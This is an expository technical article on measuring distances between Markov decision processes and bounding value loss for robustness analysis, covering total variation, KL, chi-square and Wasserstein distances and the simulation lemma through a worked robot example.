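# Bounding the distance between Markov decision processes for robustness analysis

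## What a Markov decision process is and what can change in it

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment that responds partly at random. At each step, the agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The model dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing inventory over time (Grand-Clément, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). It is now the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from the rewards it receives. Engineers also use it to verify that automatic controllers are safe.

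Conclusions about an MDP depend on the numbers in it, and those numbers are rarely exact. They may come from limited observations, a simulator, or a test that differs from later use. Robustness analysis attempts to show that a conclusion about one MDP also holds for every MDP near it. Defining "near" requires a distance between MDPs, and there are many to choose from.

### The parts of the model

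An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, rewards r and a discount factor γ. Both sets are finite here.

The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For a fixed s and a, these probabilities form a distribution over next states. This distribution is one row of the transition table, and we call it a "row" throughout. The Markov assumption is that the row depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

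The reward r(s, a) is what the agent receives for taking action a in state s. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) scales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. This loses no generality, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the best way of acting.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. In an older interpretation, 1 − γ is the probability that the process stops at any given step, with no reward afterwards.

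A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always chooses the same action in a given state, written π(s). Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states by chance alone.

### Value and the Bellman equation

The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent following it collects on average:

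V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

Here E is the average over all random paths that start from s. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

Nobody needs to add up infinitely many terms to find it. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state. For a deterministic policy,

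V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. There is one such linear equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution. A second version describes the best achievable value V⋆:

V⋆(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) }

This equation also has a single solution. A computer can find it by inserting any guess into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state.

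### A robot that works or is broken

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a robot that is either Working or Broken. Broken is permanent and gives a reward of 0. At each step while the robot is Working, its operator can run it Fast, which gives a reward of 1 and breaks it with probability 0.01, or Careful, which gives a reward of 0.8 and never breaks it. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state Working | Next state Broken |
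|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Fast | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Working | Careful | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Broken has value 0. If the operator always chooses Fast, the Bellman equation for Working is V = 1 + 0.9 (0.99 V + 0.01 · 0), which gives

V = 1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.99) = 1/0.109 = 9.17.

If the operator always chooses Careful, V = 0.8 + 0.9 V, so V = 0.8/0.1 = 8, which is less than the 9.17 from always choosing Fast. Always choosing Fast also passes the optimality test, because choosing Careful for one step and Fast from then on is worth 0.8 + 0.9 · 9.17 = 9.06, slightly less than 9.17.

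However, a shift of two percentage points in a single row is enough to make Careful the better choice. If Fast breaks the robot with probability p, its value is 1/(0.1 + 0.9p), which falls to 8 when p reaches about 0.028 and to 7.87 at p = 0.03.

### What can change

The nominal MDP, M, is the one that has been analysed. A perturbed MDP, M′, is a modified version of M. Perturbations can occur in three places.

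The transition probabilities can differ, as when Fast breaks the robot more often than the table shows. The rewards can differ too. A fall in the price of the robot's output, for example, might lower the reward for Fast from 1 to 0.7. The states can also differ. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) considers a perturbation that splits one state into two that behave almost alike. Working might split into Fresh and Worn, with slightly different chances of breaking. The two transition tables would then have different sizes, so we couldn't subtract one from the other.

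Practitioners use longer lists. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, distinguishes changes in dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, timing, and the meaning of a scene. Several of these reduce to the three above. Suppose a faulty motor sometimes executes Fast when the operator commands Careful. The row and reward for Careful then become mixtures of the original ones for Careful and Fast. A one-step delay between command and execution makes the outcome depend on the previous command, so the state has to include that command, and the state space grows. Noise in the agent's observations changes which action the policy picks in a given state, but not the environment itself.

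### Why the changes matter

One source of error is estimation. MDPs require exact transition probabilities, but in reinforcement learning people can only estimate them from data, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose an engineer watches a fleet of identical robots run Fast for 100 steps in all, records one breakdown, and estimates the breakdown rate as 0.01. Robots with a true rate of 0.03 would produce one breakdown or none in 100 steps about 19% of the time, so the record is also compatible with an MDP in which Careful is better. More generally, Grand-Clément explains that value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well for the estimate may do badly for probabilities close to it.

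Simulators are another source of mismatch, because developers often train robot controllers in simulation, where friction, mass and delays never quite match the hardware. Chen and colleagues trained policies with 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, then froze the policies and ran them under 220 perturbations. Scores fell for both groups as the perturbations grew. The robust methods stayed ahead, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels to 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 mark fixed reference returns. In a closer test of two strong robust methods on a hopping robot and a pushing arm, changes in dynamics hurt performance most, and combined changes took both methods below half their nominal score. These tests used a simulator with altered settings in place of real hardware, so the size of each drop depends partly on which alterations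 the researchers chose.

The same gap separates testing from deployment in software. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that call software tools, using a partially observable MDP, in which the agent gets only indirect information about the state. Typing errors and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5%. An error message in response to the first tool call, such as a timeout, lowered it by roughly 30%, and misleading tool descriptions lowered it by roughly 40%. The paper classes these descriptions as reward perturbations because they advertise cost and speed, but the scoring rule stayed the same, so in the terms used here they change what the agent reads. In the timeout test, the harness injected an error into every run, which is a large perturbation, and the 21 models were mostly small ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The 30% figure therefore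 measures how well such models recover from an error and doesn't estimate how often deployed agents fail.

Errors in a reward function can stay hidden until the environment changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. In testing, the agent correctly goes to A. If A is out of reach in deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite outcome.

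### The general form of a guarantee

Robustness guarantees for MDPs share a common form:

For every M′ with d(M, M′) ≤ δ, the policy has property X in M′.

A robustness claim requires a choice of distance d, radius δ and property X. The MDPs within the radius make up the uncertainty set. In the formulation that Chi and colleagues present, the states, actions, rewards and discount factor stay fixed, and each row of transition probabilities may change by at most δ. The quantity of interest is the policy's robust value, which is its value in the worst MDP of the set.

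For the robot, let d be the largest change in any transition probability, with everything else fixed, and let δ = 0.01. In the worst case, Fast breaks the robot with probability 0.02, and its value is 1/(0.1 + 0.018) = 8.47. The row for Broken may also change, but that could only help, by letting the robot recover. Always choosing Fast is therefore guaranteed to be worth at least 8.47 from Working in every MDP within 0.01 of the nominal one.

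The outcome can be quite different with another X, such as "the robot never breaks". Careful has this property in the nominal MDP but loses it at every positive radius, because this distance allows a perturbed row that gives Broken a tiny probability. Suilen and colleagues list other objectives that could supply X, including reaching a target state, reaching it while avoiding bad states, and satisfying conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

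In the study by Gunter and colleagues, X concerns whether an AI agent lets itself be shut down. They start from an MDP in which every policy within ε of optimal reaches a set of shutdown states in at most N steps on average. They prove that there is some δ such that, in every MDP closer than δ to the original, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that the perturbed MDP contains no other state too similar to a shutdown state. The theorem covers all policies that are nearly optimal in M′, whereas the robot's guarantee follows one fixed policy from M into M′. If M′ has added states, a fixed policy doesn't specify what to do in them. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that δ may be too small for the theorem to cover the changes people care about.

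### Metrics, pseudometrics and ignored differences

A metric is a distance in the everyday sense. It is never negative, and it satisfies:

- d(x, x) = 0;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality;
- if d(x, y) = 0, then x and y are the same thing.

A pseudometric satisfies all of these except the last, so two different things may be at distance zero. The triangle inequality lets us add bounds. For example, if a simulator is within 0.01 of a laboratory model, and the laboratory model is within 0.02 of the factory floor, the simulator is within 0.03 of the factory floor. Robustness research also uses measures that are not even pseudometrics, such as the KL divergence, which is not symmetric.

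A distance ignores a difference if it is zero between two MDPs that differ in that respect. This is sometimes desirable. The distance that Gunter and colleagues use is zero between the robot's MDP and a copy with two identical Working states, and the duplication doesn't affect any agent's prospects. Gleave and colleagues choose a pseudometric for rewards so that reward functions that always lead to the same optimal policies are at distance zero.

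Whether a distance can safely ignore a difference between MDPs depends on the property being checked. If all the robot's rewards are halved, so that the reward is 0.5 for Fast and 0.4 for Careful, Fast is still optimal, but its value drops from 9.17 to 4.59. A distance that ignores the scale of rewards is therefore suitable for checking that Fast is optimal. It cannot establish that Fast has a value of at least 8, because the halved MDP is at distance zero from the original and so falls within every radius, yet Fast's value there is below 8.

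Ignoring a component of the MDP also differs from holding it fixed. If a distance ignores rewards, the uncertainty set includes MDPs with any reward function, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. If the analyst holds rewards fixed, as in the 8.47 calculation, the set excludes MDPs with other rewards, and the guarantee does not cover them.

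## Distances between transition probabilities

Suppose two MDPs share their states, actions, rewards and discount factor and differ only in their transition probabilities. Researchers usually start by comparing a single row, because a distance between rows extends to whole MDPs in a few standard ways. Let p(s′) and q(s′) be the probabilities of next state s′ under the nominal row p and the perturbed row q. For the robot, let p be the row for Fast, which is (0.99, 0.01) with the probability of Working first, and let q be (0.94, 0.06). The breakdown rate has risen by five percentage points, which is also a sixfold increase. Some distances measure the change in percentage points, while others respond mostly to the ratio.

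### Differences in probability

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |q(s′) − p(s′)|

For the two rows above, TV is ½ (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. The ½ is needed because probability that leaves one next state arrives at another, so the sum counts every move twice. TV is therefore the amount of probability that has to move to turn p into q, and it never exceeds 1. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) equivalently defines TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of next states. Some papers leave out the ½, so their radius of 0.1 is a TV radius of 0.05.

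The largest single-entry difference, max |q(s′) − p(s′)|, compares p and q only at individual next states. The earlier guarantee of 8.47 for Fast uses this distance. With two next states it always equals TV, but with many it can be far smaller. If p spreads its probability evenly over 100 next states, and q gives nothing to 50 of them and doubles the rest, no entry changes by more than 0.01, yet TV is 0.5. In *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, which studies two-player games that include MDPs as the one-player case, Chatterjee (2011) considers the largest single-entry difference the most intuitive way to compare two models. *Partially Known MDPs* (Pérez, 2021), a set of lecture notes, calls this distance "total variation", so readers have to check which distance a paper means by that term.

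Contamination replaces a fraction R of the row with an arbitrary distribution z:

q = (1 − R) p + R z

*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of this kind alongside TV and Wasserstein sets. The environment follows p with probability 1 − R and can do anything with probability R. The smallest R that produces a given q is 1 minus the smallest ratio q(s′)/p(s′), here 1 − 0.94/0.99 = 0.0505. Every row with contamination R lies within TV R of p, but a row within TV R of p may need more contamination than R, because contamination R leaves each nominal outcome with at least a fraction 1 − R of its old probability. For example, a version of Fast that never breaks the robot is at TV 0.01, but no R below 1 produces it.

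None of these distances accounts for the direction of a change. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) gives an example from trading, where a large buy order pushes prices up. If the next states are five price levels, a perturbation that moves probability from the middle level to the two higher ones has the same size as its mirror image, which moves probability to the two lower ones. A ball that contains one therefore contains the other. The trader must then guard against a price fall that a buy order would not cause, and may become too cautious. Ma and Huang replace the ball with an elliptic set, which contains all perturbations whose distances from several chosen points sum to at most a fixed limit. Placing one of those points in the plausible direction stretches the set that way.

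### Ratios of probability

The KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two rows, weighted by the perturbed one:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s′) log( q(s′) / p(s′) )

With natural logarithms, the robot's rows give KL(q ‖ p) = 0.94 log(0.94/0.99) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.01) = −0.0487 + 0.1075 = 0.0588. The positive term comes from the sixfold rise in breakdowns. If the same five percentage points moved between two equally likely outcomes, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.55), TV would still be 0.05 but KL would be only 0.0050. KL is larger for the robot because breakdowns are rare, and a change in a rare outcome is easier to detect in data. KL(q ‖ p) is the average difference per observation between the log-likelihoods under q and p when the data come from q. Swapping the rows gives a different number, KL(p ‖ q) = 0.0334.

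The chi-square divergence divides each squared difference by the nominal probability:

χ²(q ‖ p) = Σ (q(s′) − p(s′))² / p(s′)

For the robot, the chi-square divergence is 0.0025/0.99 + 0.0025/0.01 = 0.2525, nearly all of it from Broken. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) analyses robust learning under TV, chi-square and KL. All three have the form Σ p(s′) f( q(s′)/p(s′) ), where the convex function f(t) is |t − 1|/2 for TV, (t − 1)² for chi-square and t log t for KL (*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, 2026).

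Chatterjee also uses a ratio distance, which is the largest factor by which any probability has changed, up or down, minus 1:

max over s′ of { q(s′)/p(s′), p(s′)/q(s′) } − 1

The ratio distance for the robot is 6 − 1 = 5. This distance is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, and Chatterjee's counterexample can be applied to the robot. Suppose three versions of Fast have breakdown rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The ratio distance is 1 between 0.01 and 0.02, and 1.5 between 0.02 and 0.05, but 4 between 0.01 and 0.05, which is more than 1 + 1.5. An analyst therefore cannot add ratio distances along a chain of models, but can multiply the ratios themselves (2 × 2.5 = 5).

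Chatterjee bounds the ratio distance by the largest single-entry difference divided by η, the smallest positive transition probability. The published bound is false because it takes η from only one of the two models. For example, breakdown rates of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by 0.009, so η = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.9, but the ratio distance is 9. The bound holds if η is the smallest positive probability across both models.

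### How far the probability moves

Relabelling the next states changes none of the distances so far, so they do not depend on how far apart those states are. Suppose a robot arm that should stop at a certain point always stops 1 cm to the left of it. The intended and actual rows each give probability 1 to a single position, but the positions differ. TV is therefore 1, its largest possible value, and KL is infinite, whether the arm misses by 1 cm or by a metre.

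The Wasserstein distance starts from a distance d(x, y) between states. It is the least cost of rearranging p into q, where moving probability costs its amount times the distance moved:

W(p, q) = min Σ κ(x, y) d(x, y)

The minimum is over all transport plans κ, where κ(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from x to y. The amounts leaving x must add up to p(x), and the amounts arriving at y must add up to q(y). For the arm, the only possible plan moves all the probability 1 cm, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 cm. For the robot, the Wasserstein distance is 0.05 if Working and Broken are at distance 1. In general, W equals TV when every two different states are at distance 1.

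Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, chose the Wasserstein distance mainly because it reflects the geometry of the state space. A fixed limit on this distance allows a lot of probability to move a short way or a little to move a long way. They think this matches the errors of a useful simulator, which usually has a small bias and only rarely makes a large error.

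The product of amount and distance can also be the same for different kinds of error. An arm that is always 1 cm off and an arm that is 1 m off in one move out of a hundred are both at Wasserstein distance 1 cm. Abdullah and colleagues square each distance before averaging, which gives 1 cm² for the first arm and 100 cm² for the second.

The choice of d determines which changes in the transition probabilities a given radius permits. Centimetres are a natural choice for an arm's position, but nothing in the robot's MDP fixes the distance from Working to Broken, and doubling that distance halves the extra probability of breakage that the radius permits.

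### Outcomes outside the nominal support

The support of a row is the set of next states to which it gives probability above zero. For Careful, the support is Working alone. If a perturbed row gives Broken any probability, KL(q ‖ p) contains a division by zero and is infinite, and so are the chi-square and ratio distances. The other distances stay small when that probability is small.

| Distance | Fast: breakdown rate 0.01 → 0.06 | Careful: 0 → 0.05 | Can new outcomes appear? | Can nominal outcomes vanish? |
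|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| Largest single entry | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| Wasserstein (Working to Broken = 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| Contamination | 0.0505 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 0.0588 | ∞ | no | yes |
| Chi-square | 0.2525 | ∞ | no | yes |
| Ratio | 5 | ∞ | no | no |

This is enough to reverse the operator's decision. Robustness papers often describe the worst case as an adversary picking any row within the radius. For the robot, the adversary picks the highest possible breakdown rate b, because Fast is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9b) and Careful is worth 0.8/(0.1 + 0.9b), and both values fall as b rises.

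With a TV radius of 0.05, b can reach 0.06 for Fast and 0.05 for Careful. Fast then has the higher worst-case value, 6.49 against 5.52 for Careful. With a KL radius of 0.0588, the worst-case value of Fast is again 6.49, but Careful cannot break and keeps its value of 8, so Careful is better. The two radii permit the same rows for Fast, so the ranking changes only because they permit different rows for Careful. Careful is better at every KL radius above about 0.011, and adjusting the TV radius would not produce the same ranking because Fast is better at every TV radius.

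*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the general rule that if a nominal row has only one possible outcome, the KL ball around it contains only that row. This holds for KL(q ‖ p), the order that robust reinforcement learning normally uses. In the order KL(p ‖ q), the divergence can stay finite when q adds an outcome but is infinite when q removes one, so the paper excludes new outcomes by a separate condition. Without that condition, a radius of 0.0334 in this order still lets Fast's breakdown rate reach 0.06, but Careful's can now reach 0.033. Careful then drops to about 6.2, and Fast is again the better choice.

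The term "TV" does not settle whether new outcomes are possible. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that earlier work on learning with TV sets used the formula with f( q(s′)/p(s′) ), which assumes that q stays within the support of p. Under that convention, a TV radius of 0.05 leaves Careful at 8, and it wins. The restriction is easy to miss. The earlier work they list includes Panaganti and Kalathil, even though those two define TV as the plain half-sum. Lu and colleagues remove the restriction and prove that the standard formula for the worst case still holds, so the earlier results extend to sets with new outcomes.

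The effect can be very large when the missing outcome is a disaster. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, propose an agent that holds a belief about what kind of environment it is in. The agent guards against a set of possible rows, and the radius of that set shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. To compare distances for the set, they took one row over five states, including a catastrophe with nominal probability zero. The expected value under the nominal row was +57.5. They then computed the worst expected value at radius 0.25:

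| Distance | Worst expected value | Probability moved onto the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | −345.0 | 0.40 |
| TV | −217.5 | 0.25 |
| KL | −3.4 | 0 |

The KL adversary could only shift probability among outcomes that the nominal row already allowed. Ganguly and Křetínský write that only the Wasserstein adversary reaches the catastrophe, but in their own figures the TV adversary reaches it too. The Wasserstein adversary moved 0.40 of probability on a budget of 0.25, which was possible only because some states were less than 1 apart. If every pair of states had been at distance 1, the Wasserstein and TV results would have been the same.

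Ganguly and Křetínský worry that KL fails just when an agent becomes confident, because its nominal row then gives little or no probability to rare catastrophes. The failure is worse if that probability is exactly zero than if it is tiny. At the KL radius of 0.0588, a nominal breakdown rate of one in a million can still rise to about 0.7%, but a rate of zero cannot rise at all.

A distance that permits new outcomes also has a drawback, as another example shows. An agent can sprint across a bridge, falling if conditions are adverse, or crawl across safely at a higher cost. The Wasserstein adversary can make the crawling agent fall too, with the same extra probability as the sprinting one. The two penalties cancel, so the agent switches to sprinting once it is 98.3% sure that conditions are benign, just as it would if it maximised expected value. Caution therefore lowers the values without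 changing the decision. Similarly, under TV the robot's operator gives Careful no credit for being perfectly safe in the nominal MDP.

New outcomes also make robust policies harder to learn. Lu and colleagues prove this using an example with a good state and a bad state. In training, the agent starts in the good state and stays there whatever it does. A TV set with radius ρ includes environments that send it to the bad state with probability ρ. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back, but the agent can't learn which because it never goes there in training. For two MDPs that differ only in which action is better, they show that any learner's total shortfall in at least one of them grows in proportion to ρ times the number of training episodes. *ORVIT* (2025) favors chi-square and KL sets because they avoid this problem. These sets leave out every environment in which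 the agent could enter the bad state, so their guarantee is narrower.

That exclusion is reasonable if the zero is known rather than estimated. Chatterjee argues that people who model a system typically know which variables a step can change, and lack only the exact probabilities. If Careful physically cannot break the robot, a KL set is the better description, because a TV set includes breakdowns that cannot happen. But if the zero is an estimate, a KL set can exclude breakdowns that do happen. A robot with a true breakdown rate of 0.01 per step gets through 100 steps without a breakdown 37% of the time, and a KL set around the row estimated from those steps excludes breakdowns at every radius.

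Mistaking a positive transition probability for zero matters most for properties that concern the whole future. Chatterjee compares a process that never leaves its first state with one that leaves it for good with probability ε at each step. The largest difference in any single transition probability is ε, but the probability of eventually leaving is 0 in the first process and 1 in the second, however small ε is.

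### From rows to whole MDPs

An MDP has one row for each state and action. The most common way to combine row distances is to take the largest:

d(M, M′) = max over s, a of D( P(· | s, a), P′(· | s, a) )

Here D is any of the row distances. M′ is within δ of M exactly when each row of M′ is within δ of the corresponding row of M, so the uncertainty set consists of a separate ball for each row. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) builds its KL set this way, and Panaganti and Kalathil note that the radius may differ between rows. Because the balls are separate, the set includes MDPs in which every row takes its worst form at once.

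Adding the row distances instead of taking their maximum gives the actions a shared budget. If the rows for Fast and Careful each move by TV 0.05, the maximum is 0.05 but the sum is 0.10. If the sum can be at most 0.05, the adversary can use the budget on Fast, on Careful or partly on each. This doesn't help an operator who always picks the same action, since the adversary can use the whole budget on that action. But if the operator chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin at each step, the breakdown rate is at most 0.03 and the policy is worth at least 0.9/(0.1 + 0.027) = 7.09, which is more than either action alone guarantees. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies sets in which the actions at one state may share a constraint like this. Budgets that span many states make the worst case much harder to compute.

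A third option is to average the row distances, weighting each row by how often a policy visits it. Abdullah and colleagues do this because, with continuous states, limiting the distance for every row would require infinitely many constraints. They estimate the average from runs of the reference simulator under a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

Limiting the average TV distance to 0.05 permits much larger changes than limiting the maximum to 0.05. Suppose the weights come from runs of 100 steps in which the operator always chooses Fast. The nominal robot is Working for about 63 of those steps, so the row for Fast has a weight of 0.63 and can move by TV 0.05/0.63 = 0.079. The worst-case value of always choosing Fast is then 5.56. In runs of 1,000 steps, the robot is Working for only about 100 and spends the rest in Broken, where it has no more reward to lose. The weight of the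 Fast row falls to 0.1, so the row can move by 0.5, and the worst-case value drops to 1.79. The row for Careful has weight zero in both cases, so it can change without limit.

For any two MDPs, the average is at most the maximum, which is at most the sum. A ball of a given radius therefore contains the most MDPs under the average and the fewest under the sum.

### Pinsker's inequality

Huang and colleagues caution that equal radii in different distances need not describe comparable perturbations. Pinsker's inequality gives one way to convert between them:

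TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(q ‖ p) / 2 )

By Pinsker's inequality, every row within KL divergence κ of the nominal row is within total variation (TV) distance √(κ/2) of it, so a guarantee for the TV ball of that radius also covers the KL ball. Because TV is symmetric, the inequality holds for either order of the arguments in the KL divergence.

The inequality is nearly exact for outcomes close to even odds. For the move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.55), the right-hand side is 0.0500 and TV is 0.05. The inequality is much looser for rare outcomes. The robot's KL radius of 0.0588 converts to a TV radius of 0.171, although every row for Fast in that KL ball is within TV 0.05 of the nominal row. Replacing the KL ball with the larger TV ball lowers the guaranteed value from 6.49 to 3.80 for Fast and from 8 to 3.15 for Careful. When KL is 2 or more, the bound is at least 1, which TV can never exceed anyway.

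No inequality bounds KL by TV alone, because moving even 0.001 of probability to a new outcome makes KL infinite. If q stays within the nominal support, and η is the smallest positive probability in p, then

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ χ²(q ‖ p) ≤ 2 TV(p, q)² / η

For Fast, this chain reads 0.0588 ≤ 0.2525 ≤ 0.5.

Conversions of this kind preserve a lower bound on a policy's value, but they can change which policy has the best worst case. For example, Careful has the better worst case in the original KL ball, but Fast does in the converted TV ball of radius 0.171. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* similarly argues that different uncertainty sets pose fundamentally different learning problems, and that results for one may not apply to another.

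## How a distance bounds the loss of value

A small distance between two MDPs is useful only if it implies a small difference in value. The standard result linking the two is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. They wanted to relate the errors in an agent's estimate of a policy's value to how often the agent had tried each action.

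The lemma follows one fixed policy π through two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor. Let V be the policy's value in the nominal MDP M and V′ its value in the perturbed MDP M′, with all rewards between 0 and 1. If no reward differs by more than ε, and no row differs by more than a TV of τ, then from every starting state

|V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γτ/(1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, note that Kearns and Singh limited the error in each entry, while later authors limited the error in the whole row. The difference is large when there are many states. In the earlier example with 100 next states, limiting the error in each entry to 0.01 still permits a TV of 0.5.

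### From the Bellman equation to the lemma

Let r and P(s′) be the nominal reward and row for the action that π takes in state s, and let r′ and P′(s′) be the perturbed ones. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V(s) − V′(s) = r − r′ + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) − γ Σ P′(s′) V′(s′)

Both the probabilities and the values differ between the two sums. To separate these effects, add and subtract γ Σ P′(s′) V(s′):

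V(s) − V′(s) = (r − r′) + γ Σ (P(s′) − P′(s′)) V(s′) + γ Σ P′(s′) (V(s′) − V′(s′))

The reward difference r − r′ is at most ε. The sum containing P − P′ is the effect of moving probability between next states while their values stay at the nominal level. At most τ of probability moves, and all values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most τ/(1 − γ). The last sum is an average of the value gaps at the next states, so it cannot exceed Δ, the largest gap at any state. The same limits hold with the signs reversed. Applying them at the state with the largest gap gives

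Δ ≤ ε + γτ/(1 − γ) + γΔ

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

For the robot with γ = 0.9, τ = 0.05 and exact rewards, the bound is 0.9 · 0.05/0.01 = 4.5. If the breakdown rate of Fast rises from 0.01 to 0.06, the value of always choosing Fast falls from 9.17 to 6.49, a loss of 2.68.

Part of the slack is easy to remove. The proof allows nominal values to range from 0 to 10, but an engineer who has solved the nominal MDP knows that they range from 0 to 9.17. Using this narrower range lowers the bound to 0.9 · 0.05 · 9.17/0.1 = 4.13.

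### Why the lemma overcounts

The rest of the slack comes from counting the same probability twice. The term γτ/(1 − γ) is the loss if the misplaced probability went from the best possible state to the worst. The term γΔ then adds a further gap on all of the probability, including the misplaced part, whose loss is already at its maximum.

Lobel and Parr trace how this builds up. The lemma's reasoning lets the state distributions of M and M′ drift apart by another τ at every step, so that after t steps the misplaced share is tτ. Adding up these shares with their discounts gives the transition term exactly:

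τ (γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = γτ/(1 − γ)²

With τ = 0.05, the bound on the misplaced share of probability reaches 1 after 20 steps and 5 after 100, although the true share cannot exceed 1. Discounting greatly reduces the effect of this overestimate at γ = 0.9, where the steps from the 20th on carry 12% of the total weight, but much less so at γ = 0.99, where they carry 82%.

Lobel and Parr avoid the problem by tracking the probability that the two distributions still share. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 − TV. Both processes start in the same state, so their overlap starts at 1. The two processes' transition rows for any given state overlap by at least 1 − τ, so at least that fraction of the shared probability stays shared at each step. After t steps, the overlap is therefore at least (1 − τ)ᵗ, a bound that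 approaches zero but never falls below it. For τ = 0.05, the bound is 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.006 after 100.

The overlap limits the difference in expected reward at each step. On the shared part, rewards differ by at most ε. On the rest, the policy earns at most 1 in one MDP and at least 0 in the other. At step t the difference is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − τ)ᵗ, and the discounted sum over all steps is

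|V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − τ))

When rewards are exact, the new bound simplifies to γτ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γτ)], which differs from the simulation lemma only by the extra γτ in the denominator. The two bounds nearly agree when γτ is much smaller than 1 − γ. They differ by a factor of two when γτ equals 1 − γ, which happens at τ ≈ 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and at τ ≈ 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The simulation lemma is the first-order Taylor expansion of the new bound around ε = τ = 0, so no bound linear in the two errors can improve on it.

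The new bound is also the tightest possible that depends only on γ, ε and τ. Lobel and Parr prove this with two states that resemble Working and Broken. In the nominal MDP, the process never leaves its starting state, and the reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the perturbed MDP, the good state's reward falls to 1 − ε, and the process moves from the good state to the bad one with probability τ at each step. The value of the good state drops from 1/(1 − γ) to (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − τ)), and the difference equals the bound. A transition error of τ thus has the same effect on the good state's value as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − τ). With γ = 0.99, τ = 0.05 and ε = 0, the discount factor is effectively 0.94, and the good state's value falls from 100 to 16.8.

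The table compares the bounds when τ = 0.05 and the rewards are exact. It includes an undiscounted process that stops after 100 steps, for which Lobel and Parr derive a matching pair of bounds.

| Setting | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound | Actual loss of Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.10 | 2.68 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 | 35.8 |
| 100 steps, no discount | 100 | 247.5 | 80.1 | 46.8 |

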